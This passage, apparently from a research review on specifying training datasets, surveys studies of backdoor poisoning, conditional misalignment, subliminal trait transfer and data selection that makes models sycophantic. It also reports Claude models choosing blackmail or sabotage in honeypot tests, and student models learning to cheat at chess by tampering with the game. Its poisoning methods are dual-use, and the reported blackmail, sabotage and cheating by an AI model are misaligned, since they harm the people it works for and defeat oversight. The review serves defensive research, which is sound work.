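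The backdoor's success was judged by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, but 100 documents were too few to create the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra clean text gave the larger models essentially no protection.

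A percentage limit would therefore have to shrink as the dataset grows. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture has about 6 trillion tokens, so a limit of 0.01% would allow 600 million bad tokens. At the average document length in this experiment, that is about 357,000 documents, more than 1,400 times the 250 that sufficed. Nobody has shown that 250 would still be enough at that scale, but the results don't suggest that the number needed grows in proportion to the dataset. A random sample of the dataset would also be very unlikely to include any of those 250 documents.

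The same pattern appeared when the behavior was switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of malicious data from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had seen the same number of malicious examples had similar success rates, even though some had seen far more clean data.

The number of malicious examples needed also depended little on dataset size in fine-tuning. In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of malicious examples needed. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 malicious examples gave a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and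 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. In the formulas they fitted to their fine-tuning results, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

The number of bad examples needed barely changes with dataset size, but it can vary with the learning rate and the behavior being taught. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed from about 90 to 20. More complex behavior can take far more. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 malicious examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The success rate showed no steady trend as the share of malicious examples rose.

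The figure of 250 may not apply to every behavior. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a more complex backdoor in pretraining and then put the models through several stages of post-training. Malicious data made up 0.01% of the corpus, about 60 times the share that worked in Souly and colleagues' largest model, but the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. These were single runs, and the 1.4% was measured at the end of post-training, so that figure alone doesn't show whether the behavior was harder to learn or easier to remove.

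### Why good data dilutes one behavior and not another

The one-step formula for data mixtures, which weights each source's effect by its share, helps explain the difference. Over a whole training run, a source's share times the number of examples processed is simply the number of examples from that source. So if each example has a roughly constant effect, the total change in a bad behavior on some prompt is:

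change ≈ c · (a · n_bad − b · n_good)

Here n_bad and n_good are the numbers of bad and good examples. The constant a measures how much one bad example strengthens the behavior on that prompt, b measures how much one good example weakens it, and c depends on the step size.

If good examples weaken the bad behavior (b > 0), it grows only when bad examples make up more than b/(a + b) of the total. This threshold is 25% if a good example has a third of the effect of a bad one, and 75% if it has three times the effect. A percentage limit makes sense in this case, but the right percentage depends on the data.

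Now suppose the prompt contains a trigger that none of the good examples contain. Training on them hardly affects what the model does after the trigger, so b is close to zero and the behavior depends almost entirely on n_bad, however many good examples are added.

This formula is only approximate. The values of a and b change as the model learns, and the formula doesn't explain why 100 documents failed when 250 succeeded. But it does show that it matters whether a dataset's good examples affect the model's behavior on the same prompts as the bad ones do.

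### Conditional misalignment

An accidental pattern in an ordinary dataset can act as a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

They then asked eight open-ended questions often used to test for emergent misalignment, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea. These are three of the results for GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes:

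| Question | Ordinary version | Sea version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party (a seafood dinner party) | 0% | 1.4% |
| What to do when bored on a road trip (a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

None of these questions asks for a recipe, so the model had learned to do more than poison fish dishes. It still did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer who used only the ordinary questions and TruthfulQA would have found nothing wrong. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning misbehavior that appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful part of the training data.

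The separation was less clear in GPT-4.1. Even with 10% poisonous recipes, it gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and it gave more as the share rose. Misalignment on the sea questions also rose with the share in both models.

In their second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat that had helpful, harmless answers, so the good and bad examples looked nothing alike. They asked the same eight questions first with no special instructions, then with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. That instruction is harmless, but it makes the prompt resemble the coding data.

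| Model | Ordinary prompts, all mixtures up to 90% insecure code | Code-like prompts, 20% insecure code | Code-like prompts, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o looks safe on ordinary prompts even when 90% of its fine-tuning data is insecure code. But it is badly misaligned on code-like prompts when the share is 20%, and more than quadrupling that share makes it only slightly worse. Models trained with just 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment on code-like prompts. Other coding cues also elicited misalignment, including a note that the user is a professional Python programmer, though the note had a more moderate effect.

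Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can lower its loss on bad data either by changing its behavior in general or by learning to behave badly only in contexts like that of the bad data. Once the dataset includes benign chat, a general change raises the loss on the chat examples, while a conditional one does not. Proportions have less influence for the same reason when a model can tell prompts apart. The benign chat therefore removes misalignment on prompts that look like chat but leaves much of it on prompts that look like code.

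The averages also hide differences between questions. In one question, the user offers to fulfill a single wish for the model "no matter the cost". On code-like prompts, GPT-4o's misalignment on this question peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell at higher shares. Noise probably doesn't explain this, because Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares (20%, 50% and 90%), and the confidence intervals for the peak and the low point didn't overlap. Other questions showed no misalignment until the share passed a threshold. Reducing the share of bad data can therefore improve the average without improving behavior on every prompt.

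Models can develop hidden misalignment even without benign data in the training mix. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters only on harmful medical advice, always with a request to put the answer between start and end tags. Without that request, 0.0% to 1.0% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned. With it, 12.2% to 22.8% were. Adding benign medical examples barely changed either result.

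So a cue that accompanies all the bad examples can be enough to make the bad behavior conditional. A likely reason is that the original model already behaves well without the cue, so training only has to change what it does when the cue is present. The separation was weaker for harmful financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned even without the cue. In the *SilentCall* experiments, however, the benign data kept the backdoor conditional. Whether a model needs benign examples to learn the condition probably depends on the behavior and on how distinctive the cue is.

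### Good data added afterward

A developer can train on good examples after the bad ones instead of mixing the two. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the harmful data had been about code. On a broader set of tests, some misbehavior hadn't fully returned to its original level after 180 steps of four examples each.

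In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), too, a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but a difference in answer length largely explained this. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This doesn't show that length caused the recovery in GPT-4o, but a developer who relies on a small corrective dataset should check that it doesn't differ from the bad data in some superficial way.

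A model that recovers on ordinary prompts can also remain misaligned on prompts that resemble the bad examples, which is called conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of benign chat. After all 10,000, misalignment was close to zero on ordinary prompts and 0.41% on code-like ones, where two of the eight questions accounted for nearly all of it. The original GPT-4o showed no misalignment.

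Still, 0.41% is far below the 22% to 25% that remained when the same kinds of data were mixed together. If the first stage used the usual 6,000 coding examples, insecure code made up 37.5% of all the fine-tuning data, well within the range of the mixed datasets. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that order matters a great deal. A limit on the overall share of bad data doesn't distinguish between these cases. This result fits Wang and colleagues' recommendation to prioritize checking data near the end of training.

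Later clean training can also weaken deliberate backdoors. When Souly and colleagues put all the malicious examples at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. In pretraining, it declined slowly. Examples aimed at the unwanted behavior worked much faster. GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned to switch to German after a trigger, and 50 to 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate sharply, to below 30% after 100. These examples didn't contain the trigger, but they taught the model when not to answer in German. Developers rarely know which behavior to target, though, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

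### How the test affects the threshold

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from measurement. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts and a stricter grader than Betley and colleagues did. Dubiński and colleagues used eight questions, with and without cues. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that reported rates depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. They tested eight open models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in the kinds of misbehavior they showed. A threshold of 25% in one study and 75% in another may therefore partly reflect differences in what the studies counted as misalignment.

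Small rates also need a baseline. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, reports misalignment rates of 5.88% and 4.52% after fine-tuning on two harmless datasets. Both are higher than the 4.01% another study found after training on deliberately insecure code. The 1.4% to 8.7% on the sea questions would therefore be weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger because the same model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of those questions. A model trained only on safe recipes, including safe fish recipes, would be another useful control.

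Broader tests can also miss the problem if they resemble the corrective training rather than the bad data. In research by MacDiarmid and others, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, a model had learned to cheat on its training tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

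### Limits that fit the data

The experiments' results are more consistent when grouped by what a model could use to tell good examples from bad ones and by the prompts used to test it.

| Experiment | What separates bad from good prompts | Test prompts | Effect of a larger share of good data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, code | Nothing intended | Ordinary | Misalignment disappears |
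| Dubiński and colleagues, code and chat | Subject and format | Ordinary | Misalignment nearly disappears |
| Dubiński and colleagues, code and chat | Subject and format | Code-like | Misalignment falls slightly |
| Dubiński and colleagues, recipes | Fish or seafood | About the sea | Misalignment falls but remains |
| Souly and colleagues | A trigger | With the trigger | Almost none |

The comparison between the first two rows is the most informative. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, secure and insecure code answered the same kind of request, so the model could not reliably predict from the prompt which to write. Training pushed it toward a blend of the two, and mild misalignment appeared on ordinary prompts at 75% insecure code. In the mixtures of code and chat, the two kinds of prompt were easy to distinguish. Even 10% chat kept GPT-4o's answers to ordinary prompts almost free of misalignment,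 but the bad behavior persisted on code-like prompts.

This suggests applying a percentage limit within each slice of the dataset rather than to the whole, because a slice may contain no good data to dilute the bad. A recipe dataset can be 20% poisonous overall while every fish recipe in it is poisonous. Similarly, malicious documents can be 0.00016% of a corpus and 100% of the documents that contain the trigger.

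A limit for each slice would catch the fish recipes if anyone had listed seafood as a slice. The developer could then remove the poisonous recipes or, if they couldn't find them all, add many safe fish recipes so that fish no longer predicts poison. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test this, but the same remedy reduced Tulu 3's false denials about inventions. Adding safe beef or pasta recipes would lower the overall percentage of poisonous recipes but leave the correlation between fish and poison in place.

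No list of slices will include an attacker's secret trigger, so to guard against one the developer also needs to limit the number of untrusted examples, whatever their share. The experiments don't supply a safe number. The lowest counts that produced the attacker's behavior range from a few dozen to about a thousand, depending on the behavior and the training settings, and some bad examples probably matter much more than others. A count limit is also hard to enforce in pretraining because nearly all the text comes from strangers.

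### Adding good text in pretraining

Besides limiting bad data, developers can add good data that addresses the same situations. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested both approaches on text about AI itself. Pretraining data contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model told that it is an AI assistant might imitate those systems.

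They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. One version used the data unchanged. For another, they removed most text about AI with a filter that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. The last two used all the data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

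Each test question gave the model a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in the first group of questions below, but not the second. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
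|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is small, and it didn't extend to the other situations. The fall to 9% is large and did. Ranking these datasets by how little bad text they contain would give the wrong order, because the filtered dataset has the least text about misbehaving AI, while the best model's dataset keeps all of it. Filtering left few examples of any AI in a high-stakes situation, whereas the added documents often described an AI that considered the bad action and rejected it for reasons of its own. In this case, setting a minimum for relevant good text worked better than limiting bad text.

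Timing also mattered. Tice and colleagues trained the ordinary model on 1 billion more tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. Those documents made up only about 0.09% of all the text the model had been trained on. After post-training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on roughly ten times as many such documents, spread throughout its training. Performance on seven general benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on average in the models trained on these documents.

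All four versions then went through the same SFT and direct preference optimization. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the version with extra text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. The version with extra text about badly behaved AI was also less misaligned than the ordinary one after this training, so post-training can reverse the direction of a pretraining effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more of a bad behavior early may make that behavior easier to target in post-training.

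These results come from single training runs of fairly small models, measured by choices between two written options, and may not carry over to the longer post-training of current systems. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which studies documents of this kind inserted between pretraining and post-training, describes mixed evidence. In one earlier study, the benefits could persist through reinforcement learning. In another, they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length, and there was no clear improvement on realistic chat and agent tests. Tice and colleagues also found that their added text didn't protect models from emergent misalignment during later fine-tuning on harmful data.

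## Why correct examples are neither sufficient nor necessary

A developer could try to remove all bad examples instead of limiting or diluting them, and this does protect against some problems. But a model can learn unwanted behavior from a dataset in which every example looks fine, and in some experiments, including bad examples led to a better model.

### What checking each example achieves

Deleting bad examples removes direct demonstrations of bad behavior, such as the short stories given as answers to simple questions in Tulu 3's data. Checking each example also makes someone responsible for it. A developer who finds a harmful answer can look up which reviewer or rule approved it, then recheck everything else approved the same way. The developer can't do this when a ratio is wrong, because there is no single item to trace.

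A per-example rule can also keep a particular kind of content out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They filtered the data as follows:

1. A language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the dangerous topics.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents.
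3. The strict version of the filter deleted all the rest. For the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, a milder version sent flagged documents to a trained classifier, which cut deletions from 9.4% of documents to 5.0%.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of dangerous biology and showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards could withstand.

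The filtered models still used the answer when a passage in the prompt contained it, so a model with a search tool might look up what it never learned. The tests also measured knowledge of facts related to biological weapons rather than the ability to make one.

The filter also deleted accurate papers because it selected documents by subject rather than accuracy. In a separate experiment, the team added documents with deliberately false biology, hoping to suppress the dangerous knowledge further, but these often raised the filtered models' test scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that any biology-like text helped the models guess the answers.

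Filtering probably works well here because a model can't easily infer the details of a virus experiment from unrelated text. General tendencies are harder to filter out because a model can pick them up from text about other subjects.

### A preference learned from numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with this procedure:

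1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student", which is a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student about its favorite animal.

The student can end up preferring cats even though it trained only on numbers. A reviewer would have no reason to reject any of the examples, because any well-formed list of numbers is an acceptable continuation.

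Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this through the model's internal activity. If h is that activity, the instruction to love cats shifts it on average by:

v = average over prompts x of [h(cat instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

This shift, v, is a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behavior when researchers add it to the model's activity. Adding v makes the model favor cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student can therefore match the teacher's numbers better by shifting its own activity in a similar direction, which makes it favor cats too.

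Several tests support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed v from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on students disappeared. Undoing the student's own shift removed more than half of its new preference. The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. For four of the 16 animals, the steering vector couldn't make the model name the animal as its favorite, and students didn't pick up any of those four preferences.

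### The dispute over low-rank training

Most of this research uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's original weights W₀ and learns a correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

B and A are thin matrices, r is their rank, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000 × 4,000 weight matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

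Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. The system prompts identified the student, a Qwen model, as either Qwen or ChatGPT.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
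|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

At rank 32, changing the system prompt between training and testing reduced the rate from 95.7% to 0.7%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact and an unreliable way to transmit behavior. But this fragility also makes the behavior easy to overlook, because a test without the training cue will miss it, as with the tags in Saxena's medical data.

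Later experiments don't support the claim that full fine-tuning always prevents the effect. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect by fine-tuning all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small base model. They used plain gradient descent, which needed a much higher learning rate than the usual optimizer. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites another positive result with full fine-tuning, in which a steering vector rather than an instruction gave the teacher its trait.

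The amount of data also matters. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) measured how far training on number sequences moved a model's internal representations of unrelated images toward the teacher's favorite subject. The shift was almost seven times larger with 100,000 sequences than with 10,000. Those students used LoRA, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about a negative finding from 10,000 examples.

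The name "LoRA artifact" is probably too strong, although rank and training settings clearly affect the result. Even if only LoRA were affected, the problem would matter to many developers, since commercial fine-tuning services commonly use it.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer between different models, which earlier work had mostly failed to find, but it was usually weak. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, only 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

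### A trait stored in a proportion

The most relevant result for dataset specifications comes from another experiment by Tang and colleagues. They counted how often each number came first across 10,000 of the teacher's replies, then built new sequences by drawing every number independently at random with those frequencies. As a result, no number depended on the prompt or on the other numbers in the sequence.

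Across four preferences and three versions of Pythia-160M, students trained on the new sequences acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the teacher's own sequences. In four one-billion-parameter OLMo models, the range was 5% to 36%. So in the Pythia models, much of the trait was stored in how often each number appeared. No individual sequence can violate a requirement on those frequencies, just as no single refusal can make a refusal ratio wrong.

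This may not apply to larger chat models. In earlier studies of GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling the numbers across all the replies sharply reduced transfer, although it kept the overall frequencies the same. The order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, seems to matter more in those models.

Stricter filtering by meaning may not help either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden traits can persist when the training text is faithfully paraphrased, and even when it contradicts the trait.

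### What else can pass to a student

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred traits more consequential than a preference for cats. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

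In both experiments, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the written numbers. A third experiment used only ordinary text. A teacher trained to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and the researchers removed anything about counting letters or spelling. Training on these answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. Training on the original model's answers to the same instructions resulted in 26.6% accuracy, so the improvement came from something in how the trained teacher wrote.

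A student may inherit only part of its teacher's trait. Amjith and colleagues compared teachers told to love cats with teachers told to hate them. When asked which animal they love, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Both groups had learned to focus on cats without learning the teacher's attitude toward them. The attitude did matter for the color crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favorite in 65% of answers, compared with only 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. It is therefore hard to predict what a student will inherit, even for someone who knows exactly what the teacher was told.

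### Harmless examples that add up

A dataset can also teach a behavior even when each example is only weak evidence for it. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on old names for birds. According to Nief and colleagues' summary, the models sometimes adopted the persona of someone from the period when those names were used. An old bird name is harmless and may be the correct answer to a question about historical names.

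A simple calculation suggests how this can happen. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the writer of its training data lived long ago, and each old name is twice as likely from such a writer as from a modern one. If the names are independent evidence, the odds after n names are:

odds = (1/1,000) · 2ⁿ

After 10 names the odds are about even, and after 20 they are about 1,000 to 1. Models don't literally do this calculation, but training favors an explanation that makes all the examples more probable at once.

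A reviewer who sees one name at a time has evidence that only doubles the odds of an unwanted persona. Rejecting every example with that much evidence would mean rejecting a great deal of ordinary text. More careful reading can't solve this, because a per-example check has to give an item the same verdict whatever else is in the dataset. Twenty old names among 2,000 modern ones may have no noticeable effect, while the same twenty alone could change how the model behaves.

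For the same reason, if every example in a dataset passes, so does every example in any subset of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which the choice of subset mattered a great deal. It used a method called logit-linear selection on 740,000 preference pairs, each with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ to a prompt x. Given an instruction s, such as one to flatter the user, a teacher model scores each pair:

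w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

The score is high when the instruction increases the teacher's preference for the better answer. For example, if the better answer is normally twice as likely as the worse one and three times as likely under the instruction, the score is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The score can be high even if the better answer contains no flattery.

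The researchers selected 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs (3.4%) to make models either sycophantic or misaligned. Every student model they trained on a selected subset showed more of the intended trait than one trained on a random subset, even when the student and teacher were different models. Some of the selected pairs may have been openly sycophantic, and a reviewer with a rule against that would have caught them. But a developer who had already approved all 740,000 pairs would have had no reason to reject the harmful selection. SALVE, the paper's detection method, found the traits because it examines what a model would learn from the dataset as a whole.

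### Toxic text that made a model easier to detoxify

Developers commonly filter abusive text out of pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still makes sense if the developer also tries to reduce toxicity after pretraining. They pretrained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text, plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of clean text constant and trained two models at each share.

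The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' responses to prompts about demographic groups. Steering here means shifting the model's activity away from a direction associated with toxic text.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
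| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without any treatment, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic, as expected. After every treatment, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was less toxic than the clean one, though only slightly after SFT. Strong steering noticeably damaged both models' ability to predict ordinary text, so a fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with weak steering and the clean model with strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was less toxic (16.3 versus 19.8) and less damaged.

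Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other concepts. If toxicity shares an internal direction with something useful, steering the model away from toxicity damages the useful concept too. They tested this in a tiny model that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. As they added training data for a rare feature, its direction overlapped less with the closest direction of any other feature. In the larger models, simple classifiers that read the internal activity also recognized toxic text better when the models had been trained with 4chan posts.

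The best share under steering was about 10%, and toxicity rose again at higher shares. After SFT and preference optimization, 15% was very slightly better. The paper recommends finding the share by experiment. That seems right, since these models were small and trained on little data by current standards.

The evidence that toxic pretraining also protects against jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

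The experiments cover only toxicity, and all the bad text came from one forum. Some of the benefit might come from informal language rather than abuse, so an equal amount of polite forum conversation would be a useful control. The result also doesn't apply to dangerous knowledge. Knowing what an insult looks like can help a model avoid insults, but teaching a model about weapons doesn't help a developer who wants it to be ignorant of them. The pretrained model is also more toxic before further treatment, which is a drawback for anyone who releases it in that state.

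### Correct actions that taught too little

Examples can meet a standard and still teach very little if the standard leaves out what matters. Anthropic researchers ran into this problem after finding that Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in honeypots, which are fictional tests that give the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations. A language model checked that the assistant had not taken the unethical option in each transcript. Every example was therefore correct by that standard, yet the rate of misaligned behavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

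They then generated new responses to the same kind of prompt with an added instruction, such as one to think carefully about honesty and human oversight, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant's actions were still correct, but its answers more often explained why the unethical option was wrong. Training on these responses reduced misaligned behavior to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

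A dataset of "difficult advice" worked as well with only 3 million tokens. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to decide whether to misbehave. The model trained on this dataset also did better on a broader automated alignment assessment than models trained on either size of honeypot dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypots.

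The quality of individual examples still matters. In the difficult-advice pipeline, a model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. This step improved examples one at a time, and it had a very large effect. When the researchers skipped it, misaligned behavior rose to 19%. The original standard, "the assistant doesn't take the bad option", was too narrow. A standard that also covered the assistant's reasons would have rejected many of the first 10,000 transcripts.

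A standard for judging each answer doesn't determine which situations to include. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original problem largely to a gap in coverage, because almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, while the tests had the model acting on its own. In another experiment, they added tool descriptions to ordinary chat training and varied the system prompts more, without changing the users' requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behavior on the honeypots improved faster during training.

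Fiction also helped in one experiment, where a large set of documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Because the stories are invented, factual accuracy would be the wrong standard for them.

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they caution that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. They also point out that training on honeypots can make the problem harder to detect, because it removes the symptom that revealed the problem but leaves most of the problem in place.

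### When reviewers disagree

All of this assumes that someone can say whether an example is correct, but for many prompts reasonable people disagree. A question about the lethal dose of a common medicine could come from a worried parent, a novelist or someone in crisis, and careful reviewers may differ on how much to reveal. O'Brien and colleagues list the contextual nature of harm and cultural bias in moderation among the difficulties of filtering. More careful checking can correct a reviewer's mistake, but it doesn't resolve this disagreement.

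Suppose reviewers agree about 900 of 1,000 prompts. For each of the other 100, 60% of them would answer and 40% would refuse. The developer has at least three options:

| Policy for the disputed prompts | Disputed examples kept | Share of those examples an average reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority and answer them all | 100 | 60% |
| Use one randomly chosen reviewer's decision for each | 100 | 52% |
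| Keep only prompts on which everyone agrees | 0 | None to judge |

The second row comes from 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52. Reproducing the reviewers' split in the data therefore satisfies fewer of them than following the majority does, and it pushes the model toward answering such prompts at random. The third policy produces a dataset that every reviewer would accept in full, but it leaves out the prompts on which the model most needs guidance. López-Ávila and colleagues' filter had a similar effect when it dropped a fifth of their harmful political prompts.

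How the developer assigns prompts to reviewers matters too. If a strict reviewer handles all the questions about medicines and a lenient one handles all the questions about weapons, each decision may be defensible, but the model could learn to refuse questions about medicines and answer equally risky ones about weapons. Assigning prompts at random would prevent that pattern, though the reviewers' decisions would still be inconsistent.

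A written policy can settle many disputed cases by defining what counts as correct. For the difficult-advice data, a Claude model applied Anthropic's constitution to each answer. The result still depends on who or what applies the policy. When Kutasov and colleagues selected honeypot transcripts with the preference model used in Claude's training, instead of a language model given specific instructions, the trained model behaved worse. They think the preference model judged appropriate behavior poorly in those situations.

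In other cases, the developer may not want a single correct answer. A model that helps with debate practice should be able to write a persuasive speech for a new tax and another against it. A reviewer can check each speech for false claims, but can't tell from one speech whether the model will treat both sides fairly. That depends partly on whether the dataset's speeches for each side are similar in number and quality.

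## How much individual examples and groups contribute

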